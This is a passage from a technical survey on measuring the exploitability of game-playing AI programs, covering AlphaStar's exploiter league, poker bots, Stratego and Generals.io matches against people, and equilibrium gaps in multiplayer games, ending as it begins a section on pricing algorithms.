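Suppose PSRO starts with rock, finds paper, and then fails to find scissors. Two always-paper players tie, and either would lose by switching to rock. Always-paper therefore has no best-response gap in a population that contains only rock and paper. But scissors beats it every time, so its exploitability in the full game is 1.

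In general, let S be the set of policies in a population, and suppose player 1 can switch only to policies in S. Its gap is then

gap₁ within S = max over π in S of u₁(π, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂) ≤ gap₁

The full gap on the right allows player 1 to switch to any policy, so it can't be smaller. The two gaps are equal only if S contains a best response to π₂. Adding to the population hundreds more policies that play only rock or paper would not bring the two gaps any closer.

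Training inside a limited population can even make a good policy worse. Against opponents who are equally likely to play rock or paper, always playing paper earns an average of 0.5, while uniform play earns 0. A policy that started with uniform play would therefore learn to always play paper, which is maximally exploitable. This is a rational response to the opponents it meets in training, but it could later meet opponents who play scissors.

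### The three kinds of agent in AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. They can see an opponent's units only when their own units are nearby. Each player controls one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, so an exact best response is infeasible to compute.

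AlphaStar first trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. It then trained for 44 days in a league, a population of current and past policies that serve as one another's opponents. Twelve policies trained at once, and the league regularly saved frozen copies of them, almost 900 by the end.

The three main agents, one for each race, were the policies DeepMind wanted to make strong. The other nine agents were exploiters, used to expose weaknesses.

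| Type | Number | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | When training restarts from the human-imitating policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters or main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions if it is losing heavily | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After every saved copy |
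| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After winning over 70% of games against the whole league, or after 2 billion steps | After a quarter of saved copies |

A main exploiter is an approximate best response to the main agents. It can rely on a trick that a well-prepared opponent would easily defeat, because it only has to beat the main agents as they currently play. Restarting the exploiter gives it a chance to find a different weakness. League exploiters instead look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter.

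At the training speed Vinyals and colleagues report, 4 billion steps take about 22 hours, so a main exploiter had that long to find a weakness before its training started again.

### Favoring opponents that an agent loses to

If a main agent picked past opponents at random, it would waste many games on players it almost always beats. The league instead uses prioritized fictitious self-play. Agent A meets a past player B with probability

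f(x_B) / sum over all candidates C of f(x_C)

where x_B is the probability that A beats B. Main agents normally use f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which gives more weight to opponents they lose to. A larger p makes the preference stronger. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents near their own level.

The table shows how often an agent would meet three possible opponents under each rule.

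| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Random choice | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The rule matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose an agent always beats 99 of its 100 past opponents and always loses to the remaining one. If its opponents were chosen at random, it would face that one in only one game in 100, and its average win rate of 99 percent would give it little reason to change. Under the main agents' usual rule, it would face that opponent in every game.

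Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as an approximate way to improve an agent's worst result instead of its average. That worst result is still limited to opponents the league has found.

### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the league in shorter experiments. These used one map and only Protoss players and ran for 10 billion steps, about 5 percent of a main agent's full training.

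| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two leagues by the expected result when each plays the mixture of its own policies that does best against the other league's best mixture. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a measure of exploitability, but the only possible exploiters are policies in the leagues they compared.

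The Elo ratings have a similar limitation because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run. Including them may have favored main agents that had already trained against similar exploiters.

Another experiment used no exploiters and compared ways of choosing opponents. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

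| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced agents with almost as high an Elo as the mixed method did, but they were much more likely to lose the ability to beat an earlier version. Agents trained with fictitious self-play retained this ability well but were much weaker after the same number of steps.

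Human data made an even larger difference than exploiters. An agent trained without it reached an Elo of 149, compared with 936 for one that only imitated people. Exploiters also started from human play, so the league was probably better at finding weaknesses to familiar strategies than to ones people had never tried.

### Signs of robustness inside the league

The main agents improved steadily throughout training. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated an equilibrium over all the league's players at each stage. It put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that the main agents were not simply cycling.

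The exploiters did form cycles, however. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million groups of three players that included at least one exploiter and in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 percent of the time. They found only about 200 such cycles among main agents alone. Main agents made up roughly 30 percent of the league, so if cycles had been spread evenly, tens of thousands would have consisted only of main agents.

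A more independent test used 17 policies trained outside the league to follow particular human strategies. The share of these policies that the main agents beat in more than half of 160 games rose steadily during training. This is better evidence than results against players the main agents had already met, though 17 chosen strategies cover only a small part of the game.

The main exploiters also became less successful over time. Vinyals and colleagues see this as a sign that the main agents were harder to exploit, but the exploiters may also have become worse at finding weaknesses. As with the learned best responses to AlphaZero, a low win rate could reflect either a strong policy or a poorly trained opponent.

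### Results against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and made it see the game through a camera view, as human players do. The final version played 30 games with each race.

| Race | Wins out of 30 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 |

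These ratings put AlphaStar in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8 percent of ranked players on the European server. For comparison, Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, averaged a rating of 6,336 over his 200 most recent games.

The anonymous games measured AlphaStar's strength against opponents who had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play. In DeepMind's announcement, Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, praised the games but added that he could still spot weaknesses.

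Recordings of the games show some of these weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues reported that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player attacks by building cannons early in the game, often right beside the opponent's base. Huang and colleagues say that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and so did not know what its opponent was planning.

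*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar failure. AlphaStar tended to ignore an enemy worker once it moved out of sight, and then lost to an attack by workers supported by defensive structures.

DeepMind's 17 test policies included human strategies such as the cannon rush. An agent that beats a trained version of a strategy may still lose to a person who carries it out differently.

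These losses do not give a useful lower bound on AlphaStar's exploitability. To give one in games between two players of the same race, an opponent would have to win more than half the time, and a few recorded wins do not show how often a cannon rush would work if someone used it in every game.

### Weak exploiters in a smaller league

Han and colleagues tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with far less computing power. Their program, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. AlphaStar's league as a whole processed training data about 50 times faster.

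After five days, players in the copied league were building mainly the same five types of unit, and most other types had gradually disappeared. Matching the length of AlphaStar's exploiter training would have taken more than 10 days per attempt. With less training, exploiters that restarted from human play could not catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and catching up became harder as the main agent improved.

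Han and colleagues responded by giving exploiters better starting points. They trained six versions of the human-imitating policy on games that featured particular units or tactics, and started some exploiters from each version. Other exploiters continued from earlier ones. For one type of exploiter, they looked for a past exploiter that still won 20 to 50 percent of its games against the main agent, and continued training it.

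The new league used a much wider range of units. Variety makes a main agent more likely to meet a strategy it cannot handle and learn to counter it, but variety alone does not make the agent less exploitable.

Training against a strong exploiter can also give the main agent a bad habit. At one stage, TStarBot-X's main agent built defenses against aircraft whenever its opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no sign of aircraft. Han and colleagues traced this to an exploiter that walled off its base and then quickly attacked from the air. The defenses made sense in a league where an air attack often followed a wall, but they would waste resources against an opponent who built a wall for another reason.

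TStarBot-X won every game against a player in Diamond, two leagues below Grandmaster. It also beat two players in Master, the league between them, 5–0 and 4–1. In the game it lost, it struggled against Lurkers, which attack from underground.

### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Huang and colleagues found the same weakness when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league. The exploiters gradually became unable to beat the main agent. The researchers suggest that once the main agent is strong, a winning strategy becomes too hard to find by searching freely. This supports the less favorable explanation for the decline of AlphaStar's own exploiters, although the rebuilt league was smaller than DeepMind's.

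The program ROA-Star gives most exploiters a strategy chosen from 193 opening plans found in human games. At each restart, an exploiter has a 30 percent chance of copying the current main agent and practicing one of its most successful plans, which can expose mistakes in how the main agent controls its units. It has a 50 percent chance of starting from human play with a plan that the main agent rarely carries out correctly, which can expose gaps in the main agent's knowledge of strategy. Otherwise, it searches freely, as AlphaStar's exploiters did.

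Getting an exploiter to follow an unfamiliar plan required a new reward. AlphaStar's reward measured how closely the buildings and units an agent produced matched the plan, so an agent could score well by producing the common ones and skipping the one that made the strategy work. ROA-Star rewards each correct step only until the first mistake, and also trains the exploiter directly on the step it missed. Huang and colleagues measured, on six difficult plans, how often an exploiter got the last step right after completing all the earlier ones. The new training raised this rate from zero on every plan to between 50 and 80 percent.

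ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and earns a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their version of AlphaStar for 10 days with the same computing power. They then played each main agent against every player from both leagues, with 100 games per pairing.

| Main agent's win rate | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
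|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Against its most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar was more vulnerable than its average result suggests. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and there were no draws, its toughest opponent earned an average of 0.98 per game. The test was also harder than one within a single league, because each main agent faced players from a league it had not trained in.

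ROA-Star's worst result, 44 wins in 100 games, does not show that any opponent had a real advantage. An evenly matched player could easily score that low by chance, especially when the score is the lowest from many pairings. The result also doesn't show that ROA-Star is close to unexploitable, because none of these opponents had trained specifically against the finished program.

After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals. Huang and colleagues encouraged the players to try different strategies and let them study recordings between games. ROA-Star beat one player 12–8 and tied 10–10 with the other two.

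Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star. But its win rate fell as they learned more about it. ROA-Star led after the first best-of-five match in both tied series, so it must have lost more of the remaining games than it won.

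## Matches against people

People can try strategies that were not in a program's training and change their play when they notice a weakness. But they play slowly and see only the actions the program takes against them, whereas an exact best response uses every probability in the program's policy.

The table lists six programs that have played people. DeepStack and Libratus play heads-up no-limit hold'em. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. DeepNash and Ataraxos play Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of their pieces. The last program plays Generals.io, an online war game.

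| Program | Opponents | Period | Games | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | Four weeks each | 44,852 hands | Won 486 ± 40 mbb/h, adjusted for luck |
| Libratus | 4 professionals | 20 days | 120,000 hands | Won 147 mbb/h |
| OpenAI Five | Teams from the public | 4 days | 7,257 | Won 99.4% |
| DeepNash | Ranked online players | 2 weeks | 50 | Won 42 |
| Ataraxos | One four-time world champion | 3 weeks | 20 | Won 15, drew 4, lost 1 |
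| Generals.io agent | Everyone on a public ladder | 2 months | 1,147 | Won 82.5% |

### Two unknowns in one margin

A match result mixes the program's weaknesses with the person's mistakes. Suppose the players alternate seats in a two-player zero-sum game. A best responder would win an amount equal to the program's exploitability. A person who falls short of a best response wins that much less, so

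program's average winnings = person's best-response gap − program's exploitability

DeepStack's margin of 486 mbb/h is not enough to determine its exploitability. The margin would fit an exploitability of zero if its opponents fell 486 mbb/h short of a best response, or equally well an exploitability of 3,000 mbb/h if they fell 3,486 short.

In 2015, the poker program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/h, a margin one commentator called huge. Claudico's strategy came from solving an abstraction of the game, as did those of the four competition programs that lost more than 3,000 mbb/h to local best response. If Claudico was about as exploitable as they were, the professionals won only about 3 percent of what they could have won.

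### DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues asked each professional to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three best performers who finished. DeepStack's policy stayed the same throughout, so any weakness a player found would have remained for the rest of the match.

DeepStack's raw result was a win of 492 ± 220 mbb/h, with 95 percent confidence. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used AIVAT, which estimates how much each deal of the cards and each of DeepStack's random choices helped or hurt, and subtracts these effects. The adjustment does not bias the average, and it removes about 85 percent of the standard deviation.

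The adjustment can reverse an individual result. Martin Sturc, the top-ranked player, won 515 ± 575 mbb/h in chips but lost 70 ± 119 mbb/h after adjustment. The adjusted interval includes a true edge over DeepStack of up to 49 mbb/h. DeepStack beat the other ten players who completed 3,000 hands by statistically significant margins.

Many of the 33 players were weak testers. Two who completed their matches lost about 1,000 mbb/h each, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. The 22 who stopped early lost an average of about 740. The incentives also may not have encouraged players to look for weaknesses, since trying out strange bets costs chips and only the top three places paid anything.

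### How many hands it takes to detect a small weakness

Suppose a player can beat a fixed program by 50 mbb/h, the margin that professionals aim for. How many hands would it take to confirm this from the winnings alone?

As in the calculation for Cepheus, the average over n hands has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single hand. For an 80 percent chance of a result significantly above zero (at the 5 percent level, one-sided), the true winnings must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero. This gives

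n = (2.487 × σ / 50)²

The margin of error in the DeepStack match implies σ = (220/1.96) × √44,852, or about 23,800 mbb. That is nearly 24 big blinds, compared with about 5 in limit hold'em, where the bets are smaller. The player therefore needs (2.487 × 23,800/50)², or about 1.4 million hands. With AIVAT, σ falls to about 4,300 mbb, and the player needs about 46,000 hands.

| True winnings | Hands needed, raw results | Hands needed, luck-adjusted results |
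|---|---|---|
| 50 mbb/h | 1,400,000 | 46,000 |
| 200 mbb/h | 88,000 | 2,900 |
| 500 mbb/h | 14,000 | 460 |

In the DeepStack match, people thought for an average of 37 seconds per hand and DeepStack for 7 seconds. At that pace, playing 1.4 million hands at a single table would take about six years of eight-hour days. Claudico's match lasted 80,000 hands. With the same standard deviation per hand, the standard error for that match is 84 mbb/h, so even the professionals' "huge" margin of 91 mbb/h could have been luck.

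A good player may spot a weakness much sooner by seeing the program make a bad call and working out why. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that the player already knows what to do, since someone with ten ideas to try has to divide the hands among them.

### Libratus and its nightly repairs

Libratus, developed by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em from January 11 to 30, 2017. It won by 147 mbb/h, which Brown and Sandholm reported as significant at the 99.98 percent level if the hands are treated as independent. This implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h. The professionals divided a $200,000 prize pool according to their results, so each had a reason to keep looking for an edge.

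Libratus used an abstraction early in each hand and, as Moravčík and colleagues note, recalculated its strategy only near the end. This made early bets missing from the abstraction an obvious target, and the professionals tried unusual bet sizes. Each night, Libratus selected sizes that its opponents used often and that were far from any in its abstraction. It then computed a new strategy for responding to them, which it used from then on. Libratus used the professionals' bets only to choose which parts of the game to repair, not to model how they played.

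These repairs make the result harder to interpret as a measure of exploitability. The four professionals together played about 6,000 hands a day. If σ was the same as in the DeepStack match, a day's average had a standard error of about 307 mbb/h, so even a weakness worth 500 mbb/h would be hard to distinguish from luck before Libratus might remove it. The match tested Libratus together with its repair process, and a frozen copy from any one day might have lost to the same professionals given a month to study it.

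### OpenAI Five

OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five over four days in April 2019. OpenAI counted 42 wins against the program by 29 teams, so 13 of those wins went to teams that had already beaten it.

If every team had the same 0.6 percent chance of winning each game, a team would rarely win more than once unless it played hundreds of games. More likely, a few teams were much better against OpenAI Five than the overall record suggests, because they were more skilled in general or had found a strategy that worked against it.

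An average over thousands of games can hide a serious weakness. If one more team had found a strategy that wins nine games in ten and had used it for ten games, OpenAI Five's overall win rate would still have been 99.3 percent. But its exploitability would have been at least 0.8, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The games also allowed only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters, so nobody could try a strategy that depended on the others.

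### Stratego

DeepMind trained DeepNash with R-NaD, one of the algorithms that Rudolph and colleagues later compared on smaller games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon platform in April 2022, which put it third in the rankings. The paper also describes computing a best response in Stratego as intractable.

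DeepMind (2022) linked the ranking to how hard DeepNash was to exploit. The ranking is weak evidence for this because DeepNash played fifty games in two weeks against different opponents, so each person had little chance to learn how it played.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) claim in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that a newer program, Ataraxos, plays at a "vastly superhuman level". It trains by self-play and, before each move, estimates what the hidden pieces are and searches ahead. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports that the researchers also trained it to vary its setups and moves, because predictable players are easy to exploit in Stratego.

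Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer at Stratego in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. The 20 games were spread over three weeks, which Infobae says gave him time to study the program between games and look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally likely to win each of the 16 games that weren't drawn, the probability of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been less than 0.03 percent.

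The match leaves little doubt that Ataraxos was the stronger player, but 20 games are very few for finding a flaw. A mistake that occurs in one game in 20 has a 36 percent chance of never appearing in such a match. Each side can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways, and one person can try only a handful. Ataraxos had trained on 163 million games, according to Chip.pl's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026).

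Ataraxos also played exhibition games at the Stratego world championship. Infobae reports 39 wins and 2 losses, while Chip.pl reports 38 wins in 40 games. Either way, it won about 95 percent of its games, but they add little evidence of how it would do against someone who had prepared for it.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash at current prices. A research group could therefore probably afford to train an opponent specifically to beat Ataraxos, which would search for weaknesses far more thoroughly than any one person could.

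### A public ladder for two months

In Generals.io, each player expands across a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base, while seeing only the squares next to their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played on the public one-against-one ladder from April 8 to June 8, 2026. Its policy did not change during its 1,147 rated games. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period.

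Regular players on the ladder got much more practice against one policy than players in the Stratego matches did. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played the program 256 times up to September 20, winning 67 games and losing 189. The site also published a replay of every game, so people could study how the program played.

Shimatetsu, the other top-rated player, lost 32–18. Straka and colleagues calculate that an evenly matched program would do at least this well about 3 percent of the time. But eight of these games were played after the two-month period, and the program won seven of them. Within the period, the program won 25–17, a score that an evenly matched program would equal or beat about 14 percent of the time. The evidence that the program is better than shimatetsu is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it is better than Mithraaaa.

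The program won 12 of the 15 later games, including 5 of 7 against Mithraaaa, so there is no sign that the two players had learned to beat it. No opponent who played it at least ten times during the two months won more than half their games, so none of these records gives a useful lower bound on its exploitability.

The ladder was still an imperfect test. A matchmaker chose the pairings, so a player with a new idea could not try it on the program ten times in a row. The program played under two account names, which may have made its habits harder to notice. Maps changed from game to game, so a player could not simply repeat a winning sequence of moves. Players competed for rank and gained nothing extra for finding a flaw in the program.

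### What a winning record excludes

If a program wins clearly over many games, its opponents did not find and use a weakness large enough to outweigh their own mistakes. This is stronger evidence of low exploitability if the opponents were good at finding weaknesses. People notice errors that recur often and that they can explain, such as folding too often to one size of bet. A fixed program that has beaten strong, motivated players for months probably has few errors of this kind.

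Even a long match against people can leave small weaknesses undetected, as the poker calculation shows. It can also miss large ones if few opponents try the kind of play that exploits them. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster on an anonymous ladder but still lost to uncommon strategies.

A winning record also does not measure the program's own best-response gap, since a program that adapted to DeepStack's weaker opponents might have won much more from them than DeepStack did.

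People could test exploitability more directly if developers gave them a frozen copy of the program to practice against for as long as they liked. The score would be the program's result against the best strategy anyone found, measured over enough new games to rule out luck.

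## Gaps in games with several players or partly shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, low exploitability limits how much a policy can lose to any opponent. Researchers can still calculate best-response gaps in games with more than two players, or in which players can gain or lose together, but a small gap no longer guarantees this limit.

### Equilibria that do not mix

Suppose two research groups solve the same two-player zero-sum game and find different Nash equilibria. Player 1's policy from the first equilibrium guarantees an average payoff of at least the game value v₁, and player 2's policy from the second guarantees at least −v₁. If these two policies play each other, player 1 therefore averages exactly v₁ and player 2 averages −v₁. Neither player can gain by switching, because the opponent's policy prevents them from averaging more. This pair of policies is therefore also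 an equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player learned. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

Suppose two cars approach each other, and each driver chooses to keep left or right. If they make the same choice, they pass safely and each receives a payoff of 1. Otherwise they crash and each receives -10.

| Policies | Average payoff to each driver | Gap for each driver |
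|---|---|---|
| Both keep left | 1 | 0 |
| Both keep right | 1 | 0 |
| One keeps left, the other right | −10 | 11 |
| Both choose at random | −4.5 | 0 |

Both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another, but a driver from the first who meets a driver from the second will crash. In the last row, both drivers choose at random and crash half the time. This is also an equilibrium, because left and right are equally dangerous against someone who chooses at random, and neither driver can gain by switching.

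Self-play can hide this problem. Suppose a developer trains ten driving policies separately, and five learn to keep left and five to keep right. Every policy scores a perfect 1 against a copy of itself. If the developer pairs each policy with the other nine, 25 of the 45 pairs crash, and the average payoff is about −5.1.

Adding the best-response payoffs also no longer gives NashConv, because the players' current payoffs don't sum to zero. When both drivers keep left, the best-response payoffs add up to 2, but NashConv is 0 because neither driver can gain by switching sides.

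### Two opponents against one

Adding a third player causes similar problems even if the game is still zero-sum. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three match, no one pays.

Choosing at random is an equilibrium policy for all three players. Against two random opponents, a player is the odd one out in a quarter of games and loses 2. In half of games, an opponent is the odd one out and the player wins 1. The player's average payoff is therefore zero whether they choose heads or tails.

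If players 1 and 2 both switch to heads while player 3 keeps choosing at random, player 3 is the odd one out half the time. On average, player 3 then loses 1 per game and players 1 and 2 each gain 0.5. Best-response gaps don't measure this risk, because each gap covers only what one player can gain by switching alone.

Player 3 could stop the losses by also choosing heads. But if the other two secretly agree on a new random choice before each game, player 3 loses an average of 1 whatever it does.

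"All heads" and "all tails" are equilibria too, so a player who learned to choose tails could join two players who learned to choose heads and lose 2 every game.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the same difficulty with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, which can happen in infinitely many ways. If each player works out an equilibrium alone and takes its own place in it, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

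With three players, even spacing puts each player 120 degrees from their nearest neighbor. If each player instead picks an equilibrium at random, that distance averages 60 degrees. Facebook used this game to explain how a player can lose while following an exact equilibrium policy.

### A small gap far from any equilibrium

Martin and Sandholm call the gap the standard measure of closeness to Nash equilibrium. Closeness here means that no player can raise their payoff much by switching strategies, though the players' action probabilities may not be close to those of an exact equilibrium.

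A policy can have a small gap and still be as far as possible from the optimal policy. If a player chooses between a prize worth 1 and a prize worth 1.001, always taking the smaller one leaves a gap of only 0.001, even though the optimal policy never takes it.

Requiring an even smaller gap rules out such cases reasonably well in two-player games. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) proves that, for any two-player game and any chosen distance, a small enough gap guarantees an exact equilibrium within that distance. The number of digits needed to write that gap grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description.

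With three or more players, the required gap can be vastly smaller. Etessami and Yannakakis start with 1/2 and square it m times, which gives

t = 1/2^(2^m)

They then build a four-player game with only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, player 1 chooses action A with probability proportional to t and B with probability proportional to 2t. Player 4 wins 1 by matching player 1's choice of A or B, and otherwise gets nothing. Player 4 should always choose B, because player 1 chooses it twice as often as A.

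If player 4 always chooses A instead, its average payoff falls by less than t, a loss below 10⁻³⁰⁸ when m = 10. Yet its policy is then as far from the equilibrium as a policy can be, because it chooses A with probability 1 instead of 0. The construction also works with three players, with a distance only slightly below 1.

The extra players matter because a player's average payoff can then depend on products of probabilities. For example, player 1's average payoff can depend on the probability that player 2 takes one action and player 3 takes another, which is the product of the probabilities of those two actions. In a two-player game, a player's average payoff is a weighted sum of the single opponent's probabilities.

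Locating exact equilibria is also hard. Etessami and Yannakakis show that estimating a single equilibrium probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which is to decide whether √d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ is at most k for given positive integers d₁, …, dₙ and k. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have been unable to show that even a proposed answer to this problem can always be checked efficiently.

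*The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) finds a similar contrast in games where payoffs depend on how many players choose each action but not on who they are. With three actions per player, existing algorithms can efficiently find policies whose gaps are below any fixed limit. But finding policies within a chosen distance of an exact equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class FIXPₐ, which has no known efficient general method.

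The gap is arguably the better measure of rationality, because a player whose mistake lowers their payoff by less than 10⁻³⁰⁸ has almost no reason to correct it. Distance from equilibrium matters more to someone who wants to use an equilibrium to predict what the players will do.

### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm, who had built Libratus, later developed Pluribus to consistently beat human professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, rather than to find a Nash equilibrium. No one knows an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium in games of this kind, and a player who found one might still lose.

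Pluribus first learned a policy for the whole game through self-play, using a form of CFR. This took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During a hand, Pluribus improved on this policy by searching a limited number of moves ahead. The search let each player choose among four policies for play beyond that point, the original and three versions that folded, called or raised more often. This discouraged plans that worked only if the other players never adjusted.

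With more than two players, CFR's regrets still shrink, but its average policies may not approach an equilibrium. In the coin game, suppose players 1 and 2 both choose heads in one round, both choose tails in the next, and keep alternating. Each chooses heads half the time, so their average policies are equivalent to independent fair coin flips. But their actual choices always match, which would give player 3 much worse odds than independent flips would.

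Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways, both with AIVAT, the adjustment for luck used in the DeepStack match.

| Players at the table | Hands | Pluribus's margin (mbb/h) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals and one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

In the first experiment, 13 professionals took turns at the table over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. Each kept the same alias, so the others could learn that player's style. Pluribus's profit was significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test (p = 0.028). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, so the result is less decisive than the size of the profit suggests.

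The second test comes closer to measuring the best-response gap. If six copies of Pluribus played each other and rotated seats, each would average zero. Replacing one copy with a person tests whether a player could gain by switching policies while the other five kept theirs. The person's average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the gap.

Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands in this test. Elias finished 40 mbb/h behind Pluribus (standard error 22). Ferguson finished 25 mbb/h behind (standard error 20), which is not statistically significant on its own. Neither found a profitable alternative to playing like Pluribus, but two players' losses do not rule one out.

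Neither test measured what a coordinated group could do. The professionals in the first test did not know who else was taking part, which made it hard to form an alliance. In the second, the copies of Pluribus could not deliberately collude, because they had no information about who their opponents were and did not adapt to them.

### Solly

Six-player hold'em may also be less difficult for two-player methods than the number of players suggests. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, point out that most players fold early, so many hands soon become contests between two players. They instead trained a program called Solly to play Liar's Poker, in which everyone stays in until the end.

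Each player in Liar's Poker receives a private row of digits. Players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, such as "four 2s". Each later player must raise the bid or challenge it. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can keep the bid or raise it once. The players then count the digits. The bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each opponent 1 unit if it was not.

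Dewey and colleagues trained Solly by self-play with R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash. R-NaD is guaranteed to approach equilibrium only in two-player games. To estimate how exploitable Solly was in a three-player game with three digits per player, they trained neural networks, one for each seat, to play against two frozen copies of it. They repeated this for versions of Solly from different stages of its training.

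The responders won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against the most advanced versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

These winnings give a lower bound on Solly's best-response gap. Three copies of Solly would average zero over the three seats, so the average gap is at least about 0.25 and NashConv is at least about 0.75. Solly was therefore still some way from equilibrium when training ended.

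The decline from 1 to 0.25 suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, but as with AlphaZero, the responders may just have learned less well. Dewey and colleagues tried a responder with layers four times as large, and it did not win more, so it is less likely that the decline occurred because the responders' networks were too small.

Solly also played 100 three-player hands against pairs of experienced players who had learned the game on Wall Street. It won an average of 0.17 units per hand (standard error 0.15). A result this far from zero would occur about 27 percent of the time if the players were equally good, so the match does not show that Solly was better than its opponents.

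A test with language models showed how two opponents can hurt a third without agreeing to do so. In two-player games, Solly beat OpenAI's o3 by 9 units per 100 hands. Against two copies of o3 at once, Solly lost 3 units per 100 rounds. The copy that acted immediately before Solly did won 15 units per 100 rounds, and the other copy lost 12.

Dewey and colleagues attribute this to o3's bidding. It rarely bluffed and assumed that others did not bluff either, so each copy's bids revealed its digits and the other copy believed them. Together the copies came out ahead, although a player who understood their habits could have used the same information against them. The result is preliminary and a loss of 3 units is small, but it fits the coin game, where two players with matching habits can take money from a third who would do well against either one alone.

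### Pricing algorithms

Competing firms have partly shared interests. Each would like to take the other's customers, but both earn more if prices stay high.

Suppose two firms each choose a high or low price every week. If both choose high, each earns 2, and if both choose low, each earns 1. If one undercuts the other, it earns 3 and its rival earns nothing. In a single week, the low price is the best response to either choice, so if both firms charge the high price, each has a best-response gap of 1.

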